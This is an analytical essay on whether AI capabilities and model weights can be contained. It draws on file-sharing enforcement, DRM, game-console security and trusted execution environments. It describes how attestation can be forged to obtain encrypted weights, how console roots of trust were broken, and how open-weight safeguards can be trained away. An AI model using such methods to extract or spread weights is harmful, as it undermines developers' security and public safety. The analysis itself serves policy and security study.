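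By October 28 the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. They could read a complete solution, so their speed is evidence of how fast people can build on published details, not of how much it helps to know only that a solution exists.

The low cost of trying helps explain why Anthropic needed no announcement. In the earlier example, the project was worth funding only if p was above C ÷ (qV), or 40%. If the cost falls by a factor of a thousand, the threshold falls to 0.04%, and it makes sense to try even if almost everyone thinks the project will fail because the goal is impossible. Knowing that something can be done is most useful when an attempt is expensive. As AI makes some kinds of research cheaper, keeping a success quiet will delay others less in those fields. The two companies also had similarly capable models and the same literature to draw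 on, which makes simultaneous discovery more likely.

### Measuring the effect

Better evidence would have to show what would have happened without the announcement. For o1, the most useful evidence would be dated records of how many people and chips each competitor had assigned to reasoning models before and after September 2024. If DeepSeek had committed most of its resources to them before then, the announcement can't have added much. This test would still be imperfect, because rumours about OpenAI's work had circulated since late 2023.

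Discoveries kept secret provide another kind of baseline. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a practical form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977, about four years after Cocks. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had by then published the general idea, and that was enough for the MIT researchers, although nobody outside the intelligence agencies yet knew that it could work. Many such cases could be compared with discoveries that rivals repeated after learning only that they had been made.

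Researchers could isolate part of the effect more directly by giving many copies of an AI model a problem with no published solution and telling half of them that a solution exists. Any difference in success would come from persistence and the choice of approach. The experiment would not measure the effect on budgets, which may be larger.

False announcements are a useful check because they give no real information that something can be done. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, and laboratories around the world rushed to repeat it. Most found nothing. An announcement that people believe can evidently redirect a lot of effort, but it won't lead them to a method that doesn't exist.

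### What a hosted model discloses

A hosted model is much harder to dismiss than a press release, because customers can give it new problems and see whether it solves them. Competitors can also see where it fails, how long it takes and what the company charges, which gives them a rough idea of how expensive it is to run. They learn this even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. Even with security good enough to stop DeepSeek from stealing o1, DeepSeek would still have known that the model worked.

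Keeping a model private helps only if its owner also keeps quiet about what it can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with internal models, so their papers revealed what those models could do before customers could use them. If a company says nothing, defenders get no warning, and competitors may develop the same capability anyway.

Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster as the gap between rivals grows, and that a country may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If so, a leader that rushes ahead may mostly help its rivals advance. With AI, a large jump in what a hosted model can do gives competitors more to discover than a small one, and more reason to spend money on catching up.

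## What lawsuits and site blocking did to file sharing

A competitor who sees what a hosted model can do still has to build one, but anyone who has the weights can just copy them. Limiting the spread of a model once people have its weights therefore means stopping them from copying a file. Record companies and film studios have been trying to do this since 1999 with lawsuits, police raids and court orders, and economists have measured the results of several of these campaigns.

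### From one index to none

A file-sharing network needs a way to find which users have a file and a way to transfer it between users. Klumpp (2013), in *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement*, shows that copyright holders usually sued whoever ran the most centralised part of a network, and that programmers responded by designing less centralised networks.

Napster, which opened in June 1999, kept a central directory of the songs its users were sharing but never stored the music. When users logged on, their computers sent Napster a list of their shared songs. Other users searched the directory and copied songs directly from those computers. At its peak, the directory listed about 80 million songs.

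American courts can hold a company responsible for its customers' copyright infringement if it knowingly contributes to it (contributory liability), or if it profits from infringement that it could control (vicarious liability). In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable on both grounds. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that video recorders could be sold because they had lawful uses, but the appeals court rejected this defence for Napster because it knew about the infringement and could block files through its directory. The court required Napster to block songs that the record companies identified. Napster couldn't block enough of them and shut down in July 2001.

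Other programmers had already begun to break up the directory. OpenNap used many small directory servers run by independent operators, most of whom shut them down in 2002 when the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) threatened to sue. The Gnutella and FastTrack networks had no central directory. A program such as Kazaa or Grokster looked for other users' computers, which passed each search along until it reached somebody with the song. No company could switch off this search system, but it was inefficient, and search requests took up a growing share of Gnutella's traffic.

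Copyright holders then sued the companies that supplied the software. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*), as shown by clear statements or other active steps. Grokster had tried to attract former Napster users, so it could not escape liability by pointing to lawful uses of its software. It paid $50 million and closed. In 2010, a court ordered the maker of LimeWire, a similar program, to disable it remotely. Older versions could not be disabled this way, and people kept using them.

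Bram Cohen developed BitTorrent in 2001. Its users share pieces of a file while they are still downloading it, so supply grows with demand. The system has no single operator, but its users relied on websites to find files. Swedish police seized the servers of the largest, The Pirate Bay, in May 2006. The site returned within days, and the publicity more than doubled its registered users. In 2009 a court sentenced four people associated with the site to a year in prison, yet it was still the most popular piracy site in Britain in 2012. Newer BitTorrent programs can use a line of text called a magnet link to find one another without a central server.

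Record companies also sued internet providers. Sony and others accused the American provider Cox Communications of keeping customers connected after more than 160,000 notices of infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

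The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and unanimously reversed that finding on March 25, 2026. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that knowing some customers were pirates did not make Cox liable, because Cox neither induced its customers to infringe copyright nor provided a service tailored to infringement. Two justices agreed with the result but did not join the majority's opinion. Record companies have since dropped similar suits against other providers. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports that the provider RCN says it is the only one still facing such a suit from the major labels.

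### Suing the people who share

Gnutella and FastTrack had no central directory to target, so the RIAA also sued individual users. It sued the first 261 people on September 8, 2003. Within five years it had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000, according to EFF (2008), a digital rights group.

That was still a tiny fraction of the people sharing music. Klumpp uses a simple game to explain how so few lawsuits might have worked. Two users each have a song that the other wants. A successful download is worth V, and sharing carries an expected legal cost of r. If the other user is sharing, someone who shares and downloads gets V − r, while someone who only downloads gets V. Downloading without sharing is therefore better however small r is, but if everyone does this, there is nothing left to download.

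BitTorrent makes this harder because people have to share while they download. If a user thinks the other person is equally likely to take part or stay away, taking part is worth

V/2 − r

on average, so the legal risk must exceed half the value of the download to put the user off. Suppose that 20 million people share music and 6,000 of them each pay $4,000 in a year. The expected cost is $1.20 per person. In theory that could stop people from sharing on Kazaa, but it is far too little to drive many away from BitTorrent.

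The suits reduced sharing on the older networks but did not end it. The best evidence comes from a study that tracked 2,056 active Kazaa users in 2003 and 2004. According to Copyright Evidence's summary of the study, *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)*, users at first shared less in response to legal action, but a wide selection of files remained available. Klumpp also cites a study of the people who put the first copy of a file on BitTorrent, who tended to think they were very unlikely to be caught or saw sharing as a kind of philanthropy. Deterring these people matters most, since everyone else can copy from them.

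Surveys suggested a larger effect. The proportion of online Americans who said they downloaded music fell by half after the suits began, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004). But the suits gave people a reason to stop admitting to downloading, and Apple had opened its iTunes music store a few months earlier. *Lesson Spurned*, a later analysis, concluded that the effect slowly wore off and that people went on sharing video and software. The RIAA announced the end of the campaign in late 2008.

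Under a law known as HADOPI, after the agency that enforced it, France instead warned people whom copyright holders caught sharing files, and could eventually cut off their internet access. *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Danaher, Smith and Telang, describes a comparison of iTunes music sales in France and other European countries before and after the law. French sales were 20–25% higher than would be expected from sales in the other countries. They rose by 30% for often-pirated genres, such as hip-hop, but by only 7% for rarely pirated ones, such as classical music. This difference makes it more likely that the law raised sales, since a general rise in the popularity of iTunes should have helped classical music as well.

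Despite the gain in France, total sales of recorded music there, including CDs, kept falling, though probably more slowly than they would have without the law. Such gains can also be brief. After Sweden made it easier to take file sharers to court, music sales rose by 36% for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

### Closing one site and blocking many

Targeting websites avoids the bad publicity of suing students. The results have varied, partly because some sites store pirated files while others only help people find them.

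The file-hosting site Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes (25,000 terabytes) of mostly pirated material when the US government closed it in January 2012. The closure affected every country at once, so researchers compared countries where the site had been more and less popular. They estimated that the closure raised three film studios' digital revenues by 6.5–8.5%. Another study found that cinema revenues rose for large films but fell for smaller ones, possibly because people who pirated the smaller films had been recommending them to others.

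The German site kino.to, which mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, had 79% of the German market for unlicensed video streaming when the authorities closed it in June 2011. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) examined the web browsing of 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain, where few people would have used a German site. German visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5% relative to the other countries. Former kino.to users cut their visits by about 27%, much less than the site's market share would suggest, and showed little sign of moving to legal sources.

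News of the closure also attracted new pirates. People who had never used kino.to but clicked on articles about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. Most of this increase came from readers of articles that named alternative sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Within six months, an existing rival and a new site called kinoX.to each had about a third of the market, and 17 other sites shared the rest. The authorities would then have had to close several sites to do the same damage again.

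British courts later ordered internet providers to block groups of piracy sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of blocking. The files stayed online each time, and customers could still reach the blocked sites through a VPN, a service that can make them appear to be in another country.

| Date | Sites blocked | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal video sites |
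|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | More visits to other BitTorrent sites | More visits | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fewer visits to file-storage sites; no fall for BitTorrent sites | More visits | Visits up 8% among affected users |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fewer visits | No clear change | Visits up 7–12% among affected users |

Nearly everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected control group. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all. If the blocks had made no difference, the two groups' use of legal services should have changed at a similar rate. In 2014, each extra monthly visit to those sites before the blocks was associated with a rise of 1.0–1.7% in visits to legal services afterwards, beyond what would have happened without the blocks.

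Blocking many sites probably worked because it made piracy less convenient. People who lose one site usually know another, but after losing 19 they may have to try unfamiliar sites that are hard to use or full of malware. Fear of prosecution is a less likely explanation, because that fear should also have reduced visits to unblocked BitTorrent sites in 2013.

Blocking increased legal viewing, but only slightly. For the average affected user, the 7–12% rise meant one extra visit to a legal video service every four to six months. The 2014 blocks produced an estimated 44,000 to 60,000 new subscriptions, equal to 2.3–3.1% of the number that Netflix alone added in Britain over a year. The data cover only the three months after each round of blocking, and some users may have found new piracy sites later.

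The effect on piracy itself is less certain. Smith's earlier report on the 2014 blocks, *Website Blocking Revisited*, estimated that total piracy fell 22% among affected users. But heavy users' visits to unblocked piracy sites were already falling before the blocks, and the 2020 paper gives no estimate for that part of the effect.

The film industry's trade association helps fund the research centre behind the British study. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*). The British results also don't all favour the industry, since blocking one popular site had no lasting effect.

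### What cheap streaming contributed

In the ten years after Napster appeared, revenue from recorded music fell by half. The American industry is now worth $17.7 billion, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026), and most of that comes from streaming. Enforcement probably explains only a small part of the recovery. The record companies stopped suing individuals years before streaming took over, and researchers have traced only modest gains to particular laws or closures.

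The availability of legal copies also affects piracy, even when enforcement doesn't change. In late 2007 the American television network NBC removed its programmes from iTunes, while its three main rivals did not. Piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4% relative to piracy of its rivals' programmes. Evidently some people pirated the programmes because they could no longer buy them conveniently.

Enforcement and the availability of legal alternatives probably reinforce each other. Netflix had been in Britain for nearly two years when the courts blocked 19 sites at once, so users of those sites had a legal alternative. Netflix did not reach Germany until 2014, three years after kino.to closed, which may help explain why so few of that site's users switched to legal alternatives.

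Piracy remains common. MUSO, a company that tracks it, reported in 2025 that piracy sites received about 216 billion visits in 2024, roughly 6% fewer than in 2023. Visits to music piracy sites fell by nearly a fifth, while visits to book and comic piracy sites rose by about 4%, mainly because of Japanese manga. One cheap subscription covers most popular music, whereas pirated translations of manga often come out before legal ones. MUSO's figures fit the view that people pirate less when the legal product is good, but they don't separate the effect of better legal products from the effect of enforcement.

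### Harm from many users and harm from one

Enforcement deterred some casual pirates and raised legal sales, but anyone willing to spend a little time could still find the files. For a record company this is a partial success, because its losses depend on how many people pirate music instead of paying for it. Some harms from AI also grow with the number of users. If 1,000 people use an open-weight model to make fake nude pictures of people they know, and removing the model from popular websites deters 27% of them, 270 fewer people make such pictures.

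The same reduction could do almost nothing to prevent a biological attack. The people who gave up piracy were presumably those who minded the inconvenience most, and somebody willing to spend months growing a virus will probably spend an evening looking for a file. In the earlier example, ten people a year each had a 5% chance of succeeding, which gave a 40% chance of at least one attack. Stopping three of them would usefully lower that chance to 30%, but if all ten persist, it stays at 40% no matter how many casual users give up.

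Attackers also lack the kind of legal alternative that made site blocking more effective. People blocked from a pirate site could subscribe to Netflix, and most people who lose access to an open-weight model could use a hosted one. Hosted models are designed to refuse to help with a biological weapon, so a would-be attacker has more reason than other users to keep looking for the weights.

Like the closure of Megaupload, removing a model from Hugging Face would take down the files themselves as well as the listing, so links to the model and software that downloads it automatically would stop working. But Megaupload's collection was about 16,000 times the size of Kimi K3 and would have taken enormous effort to replace, whereas one person with a copy of Kimi K3 could put it on another site within hours. The British results suggest that a government would have to act against many sites at once,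 including foreign ones. Blocking entire sites would also do more damage than it did with film piracy, since most of what people download from a model-hosting site is lawful and useful.

Governments would need a different legal basis, too. Record companies owned the songs and had a commercial reason to sue, but when a developer publishes its own weights, no copyright owner objects. *Cox* wouldn't prevent Congress from passing a law against distributing dangerous models, because it concerned only liability for copyright infringement. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, sees potential implications for generative AI services, but these would also concern copyright. A hosting site with many lawful uses might resemble Cox because it doesn't encourage infringement, but it can remove particular files, as Napster could.

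Weights shared by BitTorrent are harder to suppress. Mistral AI announced Mixtral 8x7B by posting a magnet link on social media, and anybody can copy such a link into a message. Flooding the network with fake copies wouldn't work well either. The company Overpeer did this to FastTrack, which had weak checks for fake files, and made the network almost unusable by 2005, but users moved to BitTorrent and Gnutella. BitTorrent programs check each piece of a file against a digital fingerprint and reject any that don't match.

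BitTorrent has two weaknesses that might help the authorities. First, somebody with a complete copy generally has to stay online for others to get the whole file. Popular files keep attracting new suppliers, but an old model larger than a terabyte might disappear from the network once people lose interest, even though private copies would survive. Second, BitTorrent exposes the internet addresses of the people sharing a file, so investigators could join the download of a dangerous model and record the other participants' addresses, as copyright holders have long done with films. A careful attacker would use a VPN or get the file from a friend, so the recorded addresses would mostly belong to curious people and researchers, but they might include a careless attacker's.

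## Copy protection and secure hardware in the owner's hands

Lawsuits and site blocking deal with people who already have a usable copy of a file. Software companies have also tried to make unauthorised copies useless, and they began long before Napster. In 1976 Bill Gates complained in an open letter that fewer than one in ten owners of a hobbyist computer had bought the version of the programming language BASIC that his new company, Microsoft, had written for it. He said the royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 per hour of work.

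As copy protection, some publishers sold programs on floppy disks with deliberate irregularities that ordinary copying software could not reproduce. Others supplied a dongle, a small device that the customer had to plug in before the program would run. Later programs recorded the identity of the customer's computer and would not start on a different one.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, explained why these schemes kept failing. Tying a program to one computer works only if nobody can fake the computer's identity or remove the part of the program that checks it. But customers have the whole program and as much time as they like to take it apart. People had broken every scheme that publishers had tried by then. Dongles also annoyed paying customers, and programs that needed them lost sales to unprotected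 rivals and to hacked copies.

### Selling the lock together with the key

Films and music are harder to protect than programs because they can't check where they are running, as a program can, so publishers have to encrypt them. This is usually called digital rights management (DRM). The customer gets an encrypted file, a licence that sets out the permitted uses, such as playing it on three devices, and a player that decrypts the file and applies the rules.

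Encryption normally lets the recipient read a message while keeping outsiders out. With digital rights management (DRM), the recipient is also the person the publisher wants to keep out. The player must contain the key to play anything, so the customer has both the locked file and the key, and only the difficulty of finding the key inside the player protects the file. As with a song, anyone who has unencrypted model weights can run them with software that makes no checks.

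Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copied files, from file-sharing networks to disks that friends hand around. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) Their argument starts from three assumptions:

1. Some customers will be able to extract an unlocked copy of anything that a publisher sells to a mass market.
2. People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
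3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

DRM therefore can't keep a popular file off the darknet permanently. Most customers don't know how to defeat it, but they can download the file from someone who did, so DRM protects a file only as well as it resists the most skilled customer.

The film on a DVD is encrypted, and each licensed maker of players has its own key. The disc holds many copies of the film's key, each encrypted with a different maker's key, so any licensed player can decrypt one of them. If a maker's key leaked, the industry could leave the copy encrypted with that key off new discs. But the makers' keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under 13 days. In 1999 a few programmers, one of them a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. They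 were able to write it because one maker of player software had hidden its key badly. The code soon appeared on websites around the world and on T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such tools.

Biddle and colleagues called a system like this weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks, because what somebody learns from breaking one player can be used to break all the others. In a strong system, breaking one player would not help anyone break the next. For films and songs, this difference matters less than it seems to. Even if only one player is ever broken, its owner can unlock a film and share it, and other people can watch the unlocked film on any computer.

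How well copy protection works also depends on how well people are connected. If the darknet consisted of isolated groups of friends, each group would need its own expert to break the protection, so even weak DRM would work quite well. Even the best DRM would be useless if files reached everybody instantly. Real networks fall between these extremes, but have moved much closer to the second since 2002, when many people still used telephone modems.

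DVDs still sold extremely well. A film was a large file at the time, and renting one cost a few dollars, so most people didn't bother with piracy. Biddle and colleagues concluded that publishers had to compete with the darknet on price and convenience, and that a copy-protected song might earn less than an unprotected one because it is a worse product. Apple's music store dropped DRM from its songs in 2009, which fits that prediction.

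The argument covers only goods that go to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and Biddle and colleagues explicitly set aside military and industrial secrets. The weights of a hosted model are an industrial secret, so the argument applies to them only once the developer starts handing out copies, locked or not.

### How game consoles check their software

A key is harder to find in a chip than in a program. Console makers have had the most reason to put keys in chips, because they often sell the console below cost and make their money on the games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) recounts a talk in which Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, contrasted a PC, where the designers protect the owner from other people, with a console, where the owner is the likely attacker.

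The protection relies on digital signatures. A company signs a program with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the company signed the program and that nobody has changed it since, but can't produce new signatures. In a console, the root of trust is usually a public key and a short start-up program that the factory builds permanently into the chip. When the owner switches the console on, the start-up program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs that software only if the signature is valid. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the game.

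Altered software never runs if every check works, but if the root of trust fails, an attacker can control the console from startup and replace the later checks.

Hackers broke the security of most game consoles quickly. *Console Hacking 2010*, by the hackers bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), lists how long it took for someone to run unauthorised software on each one: one month for Nintendo's Wii, two months for Sony's handheld PSP, four months for the first Xbox, twelve months for the Xbox 360 and about four years for the PlayStation 3.

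Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with a method that requires a new random number for each signature, but as Asecuritysite's *Not Playing Randomly* (2018) explains, it used the same number every time. Each signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number. If the number changes each time, there are always more unknowns than equations. Because Sony's number stayed the same, two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns, which can be solved with school algebra. The hackers worked out the private key this way, without opening a console. Days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011), another hacker published the console's root key, which let anybody make software look as if Sony had signed it.

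bushing and colleagues had a different explanation for the four years. Sony at first let owners install the operating system Linux, so hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs had no need to attack the console. Sony dropped this feature from a new model in 2009 and later removed it from older ones as well. By the hackers' count, the console fell twelve months after Sony closed it. They were describing their own motives, and hackers prefer to be seen as hobbyists rather than pirates. Still, their list shows the same order of events on console after console: somebody breaks the protection to run Linux or home-made software, and pirates then use the method.

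The Nintendo Switch, released in 2017, had a flaw in its start-up program. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) reported that somebody holding the console could take control of its Nvidia chip before the protections took effect. This compromised the whole root of trust, whatever software the console was running. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) reported that the flaw affected every Switch then in use. Nintendo could correct it in consoles it had not yet built, but a later manufacturing step had permanently disabled changes to the start-up program, so Temkin could propose no repair for the consoles in people's homes. At least one other group already seemed to know of the flaw and was planning to sell a product based on it.

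If nobody can change a start-up program, attackers can't tamper with it, but the maker can't repair it either.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

*Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), the summary of a later version of Chen's talk, pointed out that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One, on sale since 2013, had gone almost six years without being modified this way. It made the same claim for Sony's PlayStation 4, which was too generous, because by 2018 people were playing pirated games on PlayStation 4s with old system software.

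Microsoft's designers assumed that the owner could tap or replace anything outside the main chip. They treated data from the disc, the hard drive and even the working memory as possibly forged. They also made each key available only during the stage of start-up that needed it, so the earlier keys would be gone if someone took control at a later stage.

Microsoft did not try to make an attack impossible. According to 3mdeb, the goal was for an attack to cost the owner more than ten games, or about $600. A little algebra shows what this requires. Suppose it costs F to discover a method of attack, N people use the method, each of them pays d to modify a console, and each saves g on games. Piracy pays if

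F/N + d < g

If the research costs $1 million, a million owners share the result, and each pays $50 for a modification, the cost per owner is $51, far below $600. The maker can do little about the research cost once someone has paid it. But it can keep the cost of each modification high by making the attack difficult to repeat on each new console, and it can limit how many owners share a discovery by making it go out of date.

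Microsoft used updates to limit what an attacker could gain by breaking the Xbox One's software. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) summarizes a talk by the researcher Markus Gaasedelen, who describes the console's software layers as disposable. Microsoft protected each layer separately and changed the keys as it released new versions, so breaking one version did not help anyone decrypt the next. The exception was the start-up program, which Microsoft could not replace. It kept this program very small, reviewed it heavily and added random delays to make attacks hard to time.

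Gaasedelen defeated that program in early 2026. His method briefly disturbs the chip's power supply at two precise moments, so the chip makes errors while starting up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1% for each disturbance, so both work about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing took millions more attempts. An attacker who succeeds can decrypt the console's system software and run anything on it. Microsoft can't fix this on the affected consoles.

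The Xbox One was hacked 12 years after its release, but the attack works only on the original console and is impractical for most owners (TweakTown, *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, 2026). A later model, the Xbox One X, has extra protection against this kind of interference, according to a Microsoft presentation, *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018). Microsoft had stopped making all versions of the console by the end of 2020, so the protection lasted as long as the company needed it to.

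Copy protection on the Xbox One and the PlayStation 3 lasted longer than on other consoles (four years for the PlayStation 3), partly because of good engineering and partly because fewer skilled people had a reason to break it. Sony and Microsoft both gave hobbyists a permitted way to run their own software, with Microsoft introducing its version in 2016. Microsoft also began selling its own new games for Windows PCs, so a pirate could often get the same game without touching a console.

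Consoles have another advantage over films because a pirated Xbox game plays only on a modified Xbox, so each pirate has to defeat the protection on their own console. If the game ran on any computer, one modified console would be enough to supply everyone.

### What the owner of a server can do

Cloud computing reverses the console's problem, because the user now needs protection from the machine's owner. A hospital that rents a server, for example, puts its patients' records on somebody else's machine. To protect such data, chip makers offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and separate from all other software. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, TEEs are meant to keep data private and run programs correctly even if an attacker controls the rest of the system. Intel and AMD offer TEEs for ordinary processors, and Nvidia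 offers them for AI chips under the name Confidential Computing.

The hospital also needs to know that the remote machine has this protection switched on. The processor produces an attestation, a signed report that identifies the hardware and the software running on it. The signing key is inside the chip, and the chip's maker vouches for the key. The hospital sends its data only after checking the report.

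In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack that can forge these reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed a home-made device between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers spent less than $1,000 on equipment, mostly second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. The only tools they needed were tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

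The researchers could not read the encrypted data directly. But the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory location to the same result, so an observer can tell when a value recurs. From these repetitions, they worked out an attestation key on an Intel machine that had every security update. They could then sign a report stating that any program was running under full protection when it had none.

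This let the researchers defeat Nvidia's system without breaking an Nvidia chip. They took a genuine report from an Nvidia chip in one computer and passed it off as coming from a second computer, where they ran AI software with no protection. They also recovered secret keys from a program in AMD's protected environment, even though the processor had a new feature meant to stop such attacks.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the disclosure came weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on an older type of memory. The equipment for Battering RAM cost about $50.

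Intel used stronger encryption in an earlier design, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the current design covers up to a terabyte. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable, as the first Switches did.

All three attacks require physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD say openly that they do not design their general-purpose TEEs to resist physical tampering, and they expect the data centre's operator to keep attackers out. This is reasonable for the hospital, since a large cloud company's engineers have little reason to attack their own servers. A TEE still protects the hospital from most remote hackers, though that protection has sometimes failed. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2023 software-only attack on AMD's system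 and a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's weights through analysis of encrypted data.

Some customers had relied on TEEs for more than the chip makers promised. Several cryptocurrency networks let anyone join with their own server if it produced a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that the operator of such a server could read secrets and profit from them unnoticed. These networks have since begun to check whether a server is in a known data centre, or to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

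### Encrypted weights on a customer's machine

A developer of AI models might want to use the same technology to sell a locked copy. Banks, hospitals and defence ministries often prefer to run a model on their own premises, so that confidential data never leaves the building. To sell to them without revealing the weights, the developer could send the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine whose attestation shows that the protected environment is on. The customer could then use the model but not copy it.

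This arrangement gives the customer physical control of the machine that is supposed to keep them out. TEE.fail defeated the attestation check that such a sale depends on, though it did not involve the theft of a commercial model. A customer who can forge an attestation can get the developer to send the key to an unprotected machine, and can then save the weights as an ordinary file.

The economics are also much worse than for a console. A pirated game needs a modified console for every player, which is why the research cost F and the cost d of each modification both mattered to Microsoft. Extracted weights will run on any suitable chips, so a thief has to break only one machine, and it is worth doing if

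F + d < V

where V is what the model is worth to the thief. An Xbox owner stood to save perhaps $600. If training a model cost $300 million, a rival that could extract it might save half a million times as much. And the researchers have already paid much of F, because they published their method.

More copies mean more chances of a leak, as with approved downloads for researchers. A newly discovered flaw would make every customer's copy easier to steal at once, so these chances aren't independent.

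Updates protect AI models less well than they protected the Xbox One. Microsoft could change the keys and leave a hacker with an old version of the system. Satellite television companies change their keys every few seconds, which works because few people want to watch a live match late. A model stays valuable for longer, so someone who has extracted its weights can keep using them even if the developer fixes the protection on the next version.

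Biddle and colleagues also examined marking each copy so that the publisher can tell who leaked it. A developer could mark a model by making tiny changes to the weights that differ for each customer. This would probably deter a bank with a reputation to lose, but it would do much less to deter a spy who works there. Customers might also defeat the marks by averaging two copies, an attack that already worked well on marked films and music.

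Encrypting weights is still worthwhile for ordinary commercial purposes. It stops a curious employee from taking a usable copy, and a customer who does extract the weights has no innocent explanation. A developer could reasonably sell a model this way if its theft would cost money but endanger nobody. For a model that could help start a pandemic, the protection would have to withstand the most capable customer, and evidence from 2025 indicates that a competent hobbyist could defeat it.

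Developers can strengthen the arrangement by limiting sales to a few customers, approving each chip in advance, checking its location, and requiring guards and tamper-proof racks. Each measure reduces the customer's control over the machine, and together they make the arrangement hardly different from hosting. Gomes's proposal to run the most capable models only on approved installations has the same difficulty, since it needs hardware that resists tampering by its own operators.

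### Keeping the program, or leaving something out

A company protects a program more reliably by running it on its own server than by locking a copy that the customer holds. The customer never has the file, so a thief would have to get past the server's security to copy it. The provider can also keep improving its filters after release, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

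Customers can still learn from what a server sends them. Players of the online game *World of Warcraft* never had its server software, so some wrote their own by studying how the official servers responded. Their versions were imperfect, but good enough to attract many players. Distillation imitates a hosted model in a similar way, by training another model on its outputs. The developer can at least slow this by limiting how much each customer may use the model.

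A developer that wants to publish its model's weights can't rely on hosting, but it can leave a dangerous ability out of the model. Anyone can train away the safeguards in downloaded weights, but adding knowledge the model never acquired takes more work, because someone has to collect the missing material and train the model on it.

Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from its reinforcement learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the limit of cyber capabilities. It hoped to preserve the model's general programming skill.

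Moonshot trained another version of the model without the cuts to its hacking skills, for comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which a model has to exploit real flaws in software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
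| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The model gained 47.7 percentage points with the cuts and would have gained 57.2 without them.

One reason may be that it started late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the base had probably already learned a good deal about hacking. A deeper reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding programming test, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a model that good at reading code will find mistakes in it whether or not it was trained on attacks.

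Moonshot did achieve its narrower aim. On this test, the released model is less capable than a DeepSeek model that anyone could already download, while the uncut version would have been more capable than DeepSeek's. Unless someone adds the missing training, an attacker who wants the best open-weight model for exploiting software flaws gains nothing from the release.

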